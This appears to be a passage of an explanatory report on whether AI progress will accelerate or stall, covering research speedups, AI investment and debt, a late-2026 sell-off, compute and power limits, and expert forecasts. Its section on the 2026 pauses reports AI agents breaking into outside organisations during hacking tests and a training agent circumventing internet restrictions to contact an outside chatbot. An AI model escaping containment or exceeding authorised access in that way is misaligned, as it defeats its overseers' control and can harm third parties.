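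Overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff estimated. In the early-2025 trial, developers believed they were 1.2 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true gain would still be more than eightfold. Their error could well be larger, because AI now does more of the work and people have less recent experience of doing it by hand. But even if each person did work eight or twelve times as fast, the company's progress would not speed up by that much.

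One reason is that AI may not help with everything a researcher does. If half of the job becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Meetings, choosing projects and interpreting unclear results could belong to the half that doesn't change. People who answer the poll with their coding in mind may report a speedup of 12 times instead of 1.8.

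A second reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who used to run one experiment a day might now run 12. That is a twelvefold gain if measured by the time the experiments would once have taken. But the researcher used to skip the other 11 because they were not worth a day each. If each is worth a tenth as much as the best one, a day's experiments are worth 2.1 times as much as before.

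The experiments also share the company's computing power. If every researcher sends 12 times as many experiments to the same chips, most will have to wait or be made smaller. Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI were one-third for labour and two-thirds for computing power. With those weights, multiplying labour alone by 12 multiplies total research input by only 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. If staff overestimated their gain by the same factor as participants in the early trial, total research input grows by a factor of about 2.0.

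The polls and METR's estimate of a doubled pace may therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. The close match could be a coincidence, since the weights come from another company's budget and the poll measures labour poorly. Duplicated work would also lower the result. If λ is 0.6, as in the worked cases of the growth equation, multiplying research input by 2.3 makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

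The same arithmetic suggests that if staff did become twice as productive between Claude Mythos 5 and the October model, total research input would have risen by only about 26 per cent. Doubling the input through labour alone would take a further eightfold increase in staff productivity. It would be easier with more chips, or with methods that let researchers learn more from each experiment.

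## Money, chips and deliberate slowdowns

An AI company can get more research done by making its staff more productive or by buying more chips, but it can buy more chips only while someone is willing to pay for them. If investors and lenders stopped funding AI companies, an AI winter could begin even though AI systems were still improving.

### What companies spend and earn

Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI computing power. Most of their *capital spending*, which is spending on assets that last for years, goes on data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their capital spending plans for 2026 total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Between July and September, the four companies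 spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so their revenue is a fairly direct measure of what customers will pay for it. Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. That is an annual *run rate* of $68 billion, what it would take in over a year if sales stayed at that level. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. An August report had put it at just over $40 billion, and such a large jump in under two months is a reason for caution about these estimates.

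OpenAI's figure is unaudited, and the company did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Anthropic published its figure for investors when it listed on the stock market, so it could face lawsuits if the number were misleading. However, quarterly results are normally unaudited too.

Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on which costs you count. Its adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months. Changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can exchange for shares, accounted for $94.3 billion of that loss. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and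 accountants record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the business. The remaining loss was almost $10 billion.

### The case for a bubble

The simplest argument is that spending is far ahead of revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI together have a run rate of about $138 billion, roughly a fifth of the $730 billion that the four large companies are spending in 2026. It is fairer to spread the cost of equipment over its life. If the equipment lasts five years on average, the 2026 purchases cost about $146 billion a year, slightly more than the two developers' combined run rate. But each year's purchases add to the annual cost, which would reach $730 billion in the fifth year if spending stayed level, not counting electricity or staff.

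This calculation leaves out the four companies' own AI revenue and includes some spending unrelated to AI. Still, it shows why the boom can last only if revenue keeps growing quickly for years.

The companies are also running out of their own cash to invest. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144.3 billion more than the companies spent on property and equipment. In the same period of 2026, the difference was $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta, which spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, have stopped doing so. Only Microsoft had money left over in the third quarter. The other three together fell about $45 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites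 the Financial Times.

Large technology companies increasingly borrow to fund their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. The boom would then depend on outside investors continuing to lend.

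Critics also object that AI companies fund one another. Anthropic's listing included plans to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Anthropic in turn has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, and some of that money will presumably pay for these investors' chips and data centres. Nvidia and two other chipmakers are also backing Meta's plan to raise $95 billion.

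Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. The developer may use the chips to earn far more than they cost. But if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer.

Evidence from buyers is also mixed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents widely, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Companies may be paying for experiments, as many buyers of expert systems did, or the benefits may take longer to appear.

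AI may reduce some of the profits that pay for it. Google's revenue from search and other advertising grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, according to *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026). Google's management admits that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

### The sell-off of November 2026

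Investors began to act on these worries in the autumn. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and then fell. It fell faster after voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections in early November, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 25 November an index of the 100 largest Nasdaq companies had briefly dropped 20 per cent below its high.

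The bond market showed more specific signs of trouble. CoreWeave borrows money to build data centres and rents out the computing power. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 per cent, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*. A company that borrowed $1 billion at that rate would owe about $180 million a year in interest, which few data centres could earn on top of their other costs. The cost of insuring against a default also reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX.

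Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG, quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), said higher interest rates had undermined confidence in how companies finance the AI expansion. New American tariffs, rising inflation and a leadership crisis at Nvidia also contributed to the fall in share prices, so it did not simply reflect investors' judgement of AI.

Share prices then partly recovered. On 1 December, Nvidia's shares were still about 34 per cent below their October record, but the broader S&P 500 index was up about 8 per cent for the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 on 18 November. They fell below $74 a week later and then rose to almost $111.

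A fall in share prices can help cause an AI winter by making it harder to raise money. So far, money has been available. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's share sale, which took place during the sell-off, at $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut in history. However, the spending plans in Fitzgerald's count date from October, so they don't show how companies responded to the worst weeks. The companies' plans for 2027 will show that better.

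### Why a crash might be milder than a winter

The strongest reply to the bubble argument is that customers are paying. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year, and its five largest account for only about a quarter of revenue. Sales at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48 per cent in the third quarter, to $33.2 billion, while Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Cloud revenue includes some of AI developers' spending, so adding these figures together would count some money twice. But the growth is much too broad to come from a few experimental projects.

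In *The end of the winters*, Fenollosa (2025) accepts that share prices are in a bubble but expects an "AI autumn" at worst. He argues that past winters left researchers with mostly useless models, whereas today's models would stay useful for decades even if they never improved. If money ran out, researchers could concentrate on making models smaller and more efficient.

Falling prices support him in one respect. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. A customer who finds today's best model too expensive may be able to afford the same performance next year. But developers must then sell far more, or persuade customers to buy better models, just to keep their revenue steady. If prices fall fivefold and revenue rises 12-fold, customers are buying the equivalent of 60 times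 as much of the old performance. Anthropic has managed something like this for a year, but repeating it several times would be much harder.

Fenollosa's argument is better evidence that people will keep using AI than that investors will keep funding it, because investors who overpay for shares in a company can get poor returns even if its product is useful.

### Comparison with the telecom crash

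Investment in a technology can fall while its use keeps growing, as happened in telecommunications around 2001. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because of claims that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, when it was really doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products. New equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, so much of the new cable lay unused. Investment fell sharply for several years, and companies as large as WorldCom went bankrupt, but internet traffic kept growing.

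| | Earlier AI winters | Telecom crash | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | A few government agencies, later joined by companies | Telecom companies, lenders, shareholders | A few very large companies, lenders, shareholders |
| Revenue | Small, partly from customers who were experimenting | Large, but far below forecasts | Large and growing fast |
| Debt | Played little part | Heavy | Rising quickly |
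| Cheaper alternative | Human translators, ordinary engineering, standard workstations | More data through each existing fibre | Older or smaller AI models |
| What remained, or would remain | Ideas and software | Cable usable for decades | Models, buildings and chips that age quickly |

The present boom differs greatly from those before the earlier winters in revenue and usefulness, but its finances look more like those of the telecoms boom. AI has many more funders than in 1973 or 1987, but that offers limited protection because they might withdraw together. Rising interest rates affect all of them, and a failure at one large developer would hurt its suppliers, lenders and investors at once.

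Chips also lose value faster than cable. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar spent on chips three years ago bought only about 30 per cent as much performance as a dollar spent today. If data centres stood idle for several years after a crash, their buildings and power connections would probably be worth more than the chips inside.

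The halving of investment that *The Prospect of an AI Winter* counts as a winter might not look like one today. It would bankrupt many companies, but half of $730 billion is $365 billion. That is almost 50 per cent more than the four companies spent in 2024, two years into the ChatGPT boom, which was roughly $250 billion based on Fitzgerald's figures.

### What a spending freeze would do

A worked example shows how much AI progress depends on rising spending. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, since doubling either has about the same effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. If software efficiency also grows threefold a year, effective compute grows about 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year.

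If companies stopped increasing their spending on training, better chips would still give them about 1.49 times as much computing power for the same money each year. Effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year (1.49 × 3). On a logarithmic scale, which suits exponential growth, that is about 55 per cent of the old 15-fold pace (log 4.5 / log 15). If the Epoch Capabilities Index slowed in proportion, it would gain about eight points a year instead of 14, which is roughly its pace before the speed-up of 2024, a period few people would have called a plateau.

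In this calculation, even a sharp cut in spending would not stop progress. If spending on training fell by half and stayed there, effective compute would grow about 2.2-fold in the first year and 4.5-fold each year after that. Developers could also rent idle chips cheaply from struggling companies, so training compute might not fall.

The trouble is that the calculation assumes software keeps improving threefold a year, although researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in OpenAI's research input. If staff numbers and spending both stay flat, better chips alone raise research input by 1.49^(2/3), or about 1.3 times a year, instead of the threefold growth of recent years. With *r* at 1 and λ at 0.6, the growth equation for ideas gives these results:

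| Time after the freeze | Growth in effective compute if software progress is unaffected | Growth if software progress depends on research input |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 4.5 times | 3.7 times |
| Second year | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| Third year | 4.5 times | 2.6 times |
| Long run | 4.5 times | 1.9 times |

Progress would slow to about 35 per cent of its old pace by the third year and about 25 per cent in the long run. The slowdown is gradual because the freeze leaves existing research capacity in place and stops only the growth in resources that used to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

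Chips might improve more slowly too, since their makers pay for new designs out of sales. Performance per dollar grew only about 6 per cent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024 before a new generation of Nvidia chips raised the average. But Nvidia earns relatively high margins and could cut its prices in a slump, which would give buyers more computing power for their money.

The largest omission may be AI's own contribution to research. If each new model replaced more human labour, research input would grow faster than 1.3 times a year even with a fixed budget. The right-hand column is therefore a reasonable guess for a world where AI continues to help researchers only modestly. If the feedback became self-sustaining, a freeze would only delay the acceleration.

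### Chips, memory and power

Growth in training compute may slow even if investors keep funding AI. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer or using a larger share of the available chips, but both methods have limits.

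Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because better chips and methods will appear before they finish. Developers will reach that length around 2027 on current trends. If training compute then grew only as fast as chip sales, effective compute would grow 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year, about three-quarters of the present pace on a logarithmic scale. This slowdown could look like the start of a plateau on a capability chart, even if nobody had lost confidence in AI.

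Memory chips are another possible constraint. An AI processor repeatedly fetches a model's weights from fast memory and sits idle when they arrive too slowly. Demand for the memory chips used in AI data centres has soared, which has benefited makers such as SK Hynix and Samsung. When supply cannot keep up, prices rise, and buyers spend more without getting more computing power. Capital spending can therefore grow faster than AI's physical resources.

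Electricity is harder to add quickly, because power stations and grid connections can take years to build. Suppose a training run needs 200 megawatts today. If training compute grows fivefold each year, runs stay the same length, and chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt each year, the power required grows about 3.3-fold a year (5 / 1.5). After two years the run would need about 2,200 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Developers can split a run between several sites, but the total demand for power stays about the same.

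Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Local opposition could have a larger effect. After the midterm elections, analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

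When chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a loss of 30 per cent is equivalent to a delay of about five months. Companies could also build elsewhere. Supply limits of this size would slow the boom without ending it, and they might prevent some of the kind of overbuilding that ruined telecom companies. They are most dangerous for companies that have borrowed to pay for data centres they cannot open on time.

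### The pauses of 2026

Some of the slowdowns in 2026 were deliberate. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations, during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

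OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of the month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

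Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a wider slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models.

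The US government refused to impose a slowdown. Late in September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The Democrats' gains in November may change this policy. According to CNA's report on the sell-off, those gains are likely to bring more regulation and make the expansion of data centres slower and more expensive.

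### What a pause is evidence for

In a winter, companies stop because they cannot raise money or because customers have lost interest. In these pauses, the companies kept their chips and staff and could restart training whenever they chose. Anthropic went on to raise more than $80 billion. Research may also have continued in areas that the pauses did not cover, so the companies may be able to make up some of the lost time.

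Pauses of a few weeks are also too short to show up in public measures of progress. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 14 points a year, two weeks without progress would leave it about half a point behind, which is less than the error in a single model's score. A six-month pause would leave it about seven points behind and could be mistaken for a technical plateau until training resumed.

The pauses aren't good evidence of a coming explosion either. Companies stopped because agents left the environments meant to contain them. Whether that happens depends on what the agents can do and how well the company controls them, so the same failures could occur if capabilities were growing steadily or had stopped growing. A break-in at Hugging Face also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up AI research. The incidents do suggest that the systems can act effectively without help, which counts against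 the idea that today's agents are mostly hype.

A company may also announce a pause because calling a system too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful, or because a safety delay is less embarrassing than a disappointing product. There is no particular evidence that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for such reasons, and the break-ins were real, but outsiders have to rely largely on the company's account of why it stopped.

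Deliberate slowdowns and money problems could reinforce each other. About $70 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments is due within 12 months, slightly more than its current annual run rate. A long pause would delay new products while these bills came due. Lenders might then withdraw, and the deliberate slowdown would become an AI winter.

Financial pressure could also make companies less willing to pause. Leicht expects that during a plateau the industry would press governments to loosen safety rules in order to revive progress. Amodei promised on the day of Anthropic's listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Keeping that promise will be much harder if Anthropic's revenue stops growing.

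## Forecasts, expert surveys and their track record

Companies act on forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do when they borrow to build data centres or pause training. AI researchers, forecasting panels and small teams of modellers also publish such forecasts. Their dates for advanced AI differ by decades. Some earlier forecasts predicted progress too early, and others too late.

### What AI researchers expect

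The research project AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some questions ask respondents to suppose that such machines exist and to estimate what would follow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the median answers from the first three surveys:

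| After high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

ChatGPT was released between the second and third surveys. In the third, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier than they had in the second, but their view of what would happen after it arrived hardly changed.

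Another question describes the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer is about an even chance that the argument is broadly correct, but answers vary widely. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 per cent of respondents rated the argument likely or quite likely, and 50 per cent rated it unlikely or quite unlikely.

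The even chance for the argument and the 20 per cent chance of explosive progress are roughly consistent, because the first covers five years and the second covers two. A constant risk that adds up to 20 per cent over two years adds up to 43 per cent over five. Over 30 years it would reach 96 per cent, well above the median answer of 80 per cent, so respondents seem to think that an explosion that doesn't come early is less likely to come at all.

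These answers are weak evidence about when an intelligence explosion might start. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work such as wiring a house, but a feedback loop in AI research could begin long before robots can do that.

AI Impacts published the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly all the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research was available. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. About 10 per cent of those invited took part, and the sample probably includes too few employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

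Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that agents would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will find it harder to check any forecast of an intelligence explosion.

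A more recent poll provides much weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26 per cent of them thought recursive self-improvement already existed. Even if the sample were random, that figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points. Some respondents probably counted any AI help with AI research, rather than only a process that runs with little human involvement. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

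### How definitions move the dates

Respondents to the 2024 survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50 per cent date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every *task*, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. AI Impacts found similar gaps in earlier surveys and cannot fully explain them. One possible reason is that the occupation question comes after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may remind people of practical difficulties.

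Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance, and their combined answer was 17 years from then. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the date a survey reports for a milestone also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each answer and then combine the curves. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the mean is 40 per cent but the median is 20.

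The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. Together, the two figures imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, rather than the 50 per cent that a median date might suggest.

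The panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally seemed to give a 23 per cent probability that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. After a critic objected, the institute corrected the description to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to judge in 2030 that a rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain of that 23 per cent share would see no chance of a majority choosing the rapid scenario.

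Thousands of people post and update their estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In the July 2026 copy of its question list, the forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker definition covers tasks such as holding a convincing conversation and learning an old video game. The stronger one also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so some of the four-year gap reflects how long forecasters expect progress in robotics to take.

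| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
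| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

None of these events is an intelligence explosion. An explosion in software alone could come before most of them, and general AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion if the returns to research effort are below 1.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion. It describes, month by month, how an American company automates programming in March 2027 and AI research in August, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Its specific dates and numbers make it easier to check than most forecasts.

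In early 2026 the group published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario puts the automation of AI research 28 months after its publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would take 43 months, until November 2028. In August 2026 Kokotajlo similarly gave a 50 per cent chance that it would happen before 2029.

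The group revised its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously expected the fastest progress, so the others presumably changed their forecasts more.

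The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its central estimates put the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.7 times, which the scenario does not reach until five months later. This comparison covers only research speed, whereas the earlier grading covered many quantities, so AI could still be behind the scenario elsewhere. The lead could also disappear at the low end of METR's range. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

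Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article adds that even in the small AI safety community, most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

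Many of these revisions rely on the same report by METR, so they are not independent evidence. Mother Jones describes the report as the most influential new evidence, and Lifland and colleagues based their update on it. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the forecasters were mostly trusting METR's judgement. If METR is wrong about how much AI has sped up research, many of the new forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

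### How typical the early optimists were

Sceptics often answer such forecasts by quoting old predictions. The most famous comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do. Many accounts date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The forecast failed whichever date is right. But in context, Simon was making an economic argument about which jobs people would keep. He expected people to still have an advantage in work that requires flexible movement in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service.

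Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, forty years after his prediction.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. This is a fair example of a failed forecast, though "a generation" is imprecise. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, after which it would educate itself to genius level within months. This more extreme prediction is probably not a fair example, because Minsky denied having said it and Muehlhauser found several plain errors in the article. Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years.

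Muehlhauser's review suggests that the famous optimists were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. No such machine existed by 2022, when the 50 years ended, so almost 60 per cent of the respondents were too early.

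The survey came after some of the early disappointments, and researchers might have been more confident ten years earlier. Muehlhauser accepts that overoptimism was widespread in the early years but objects that later writers exaggerate it. He thinks experts became more cautious after about 1973 partly because they learned from the earlier failures. The record is therefore a better reason to distrust confident dates than to conclude that AI researchers always promise too much.

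### Winters that did not arrive

Forecasts of another winter have failed too. In 2018 the researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in an essay called *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way* that deep learning had been oversold and that self-driving cars were exposing its limits. In January 2020 the BBC asked whether the field was about to enter a winter. OpenAI released GPT-3 that summer and ChatGPT two years later, and a much larger boom followed.

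Early in 2023, William Eden argued in a social media thread that an AI winter was coming. He thought few valuable parts of the economy could use systems that were right only 99 per cent of the time, and that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a web search. If the price of a given level of performance falls at least fivefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, that cost gap would have closed in about a year.

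*The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Erich Grunewald's reply to Eden, gave a winter a 5 per cent chance by 2030. Grunewald defined a winter as a halving of annual investment and thought one "really unlikely". If AI disappointed people, he thought investment might merely level off.

So far he looks right, as spending on AI is far higher in 2026 than when he wrote. But the question stays open until 2030, and the November sell-off shows how he could still be proved wrong. His definition is easier to meet than it sounds. Grunewald noted that corporate investment in AI seemed to have fallen 49 per cent between 2014 and 2015, but nobody remembers that period as a winter. He later described the definition as perhaps too inclusive.

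### Recent forecasts that were too cautious

In the past few years, experts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. That expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio.

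The AI Impacts surveys show another sign of excessive caution. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys (or 13, using AI Impacts' later recalculation of the 2022 date as 2060), then five years closer in 2024. Forecasters who use all their evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because they would already have made any change they could predict. Two large revisions in the same direction are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest that researchers were slow to react.

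Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks do not necessarily underestimate other kinds of progress. A panel could be too cautious about mathematics problems while expecting too much of household robots. A model can also pass a test years before businesses use it well.

### What a track record can show

A common way to score a forecast is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Grunewald's 5 per cent can be compared with a forecaster who simply uses the rate of two winters in 70 years, which gives about 18 per cent for the seven years to 2030:

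| | Score if no winter comes | Score if one does |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald (5%) | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| Past rate (18%) | 0.03 | 0.67 |

If no winter comes, the result will favour Grunewald's forecast over the past rate by a factor of only 1.16, because he gave that outcome a probability of 95 per cent and the past rate implies 82. A winter would count much more strongly against him, by a factor of about 3.6. Judging whether he is generally a good forecaster would take many forecasts, because even a reliable forecaster who gives 5 per cent to each of 20 separate events should expect about one of them to happen.

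An intelligence explosion can probably happen only once, so a simple count of failed predictions is misleading. Every predicted date that passed before the explosion began would have been wrong, so we should expect a long list of failures whether the event is a year away or impossible. Forecasts should instead be judged by how much confidence people placed in the dates that passed. A forecaster who gave a 90 per cent chance of an explosion by 2000 has lost far more credibility than one who gave 10 per cent.

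Forecasts of another winter have the same problem, since all of them will have failed until one succeeds. Most also lack a date. Piekniewski compared his prediction to predicting a stock-market crash, which is nearly certain to happen eventually but impossible to time. A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, so it deserves no credit if a winter eventually comes. Readers can still check the reasons given for it, such as Eden's point about the cost of a query.

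Intermediate predictions are the best remedy for both problems. *AI 2027* gave numerical predictions for 2025 and 2026, so readers could start checking its accuracy before the intelligence explosion it predicted was due. Someone who expects a winter could likewise forecast next year's capital spending, the revenue of the largest developers or the interest rates those developers pay on their debt.

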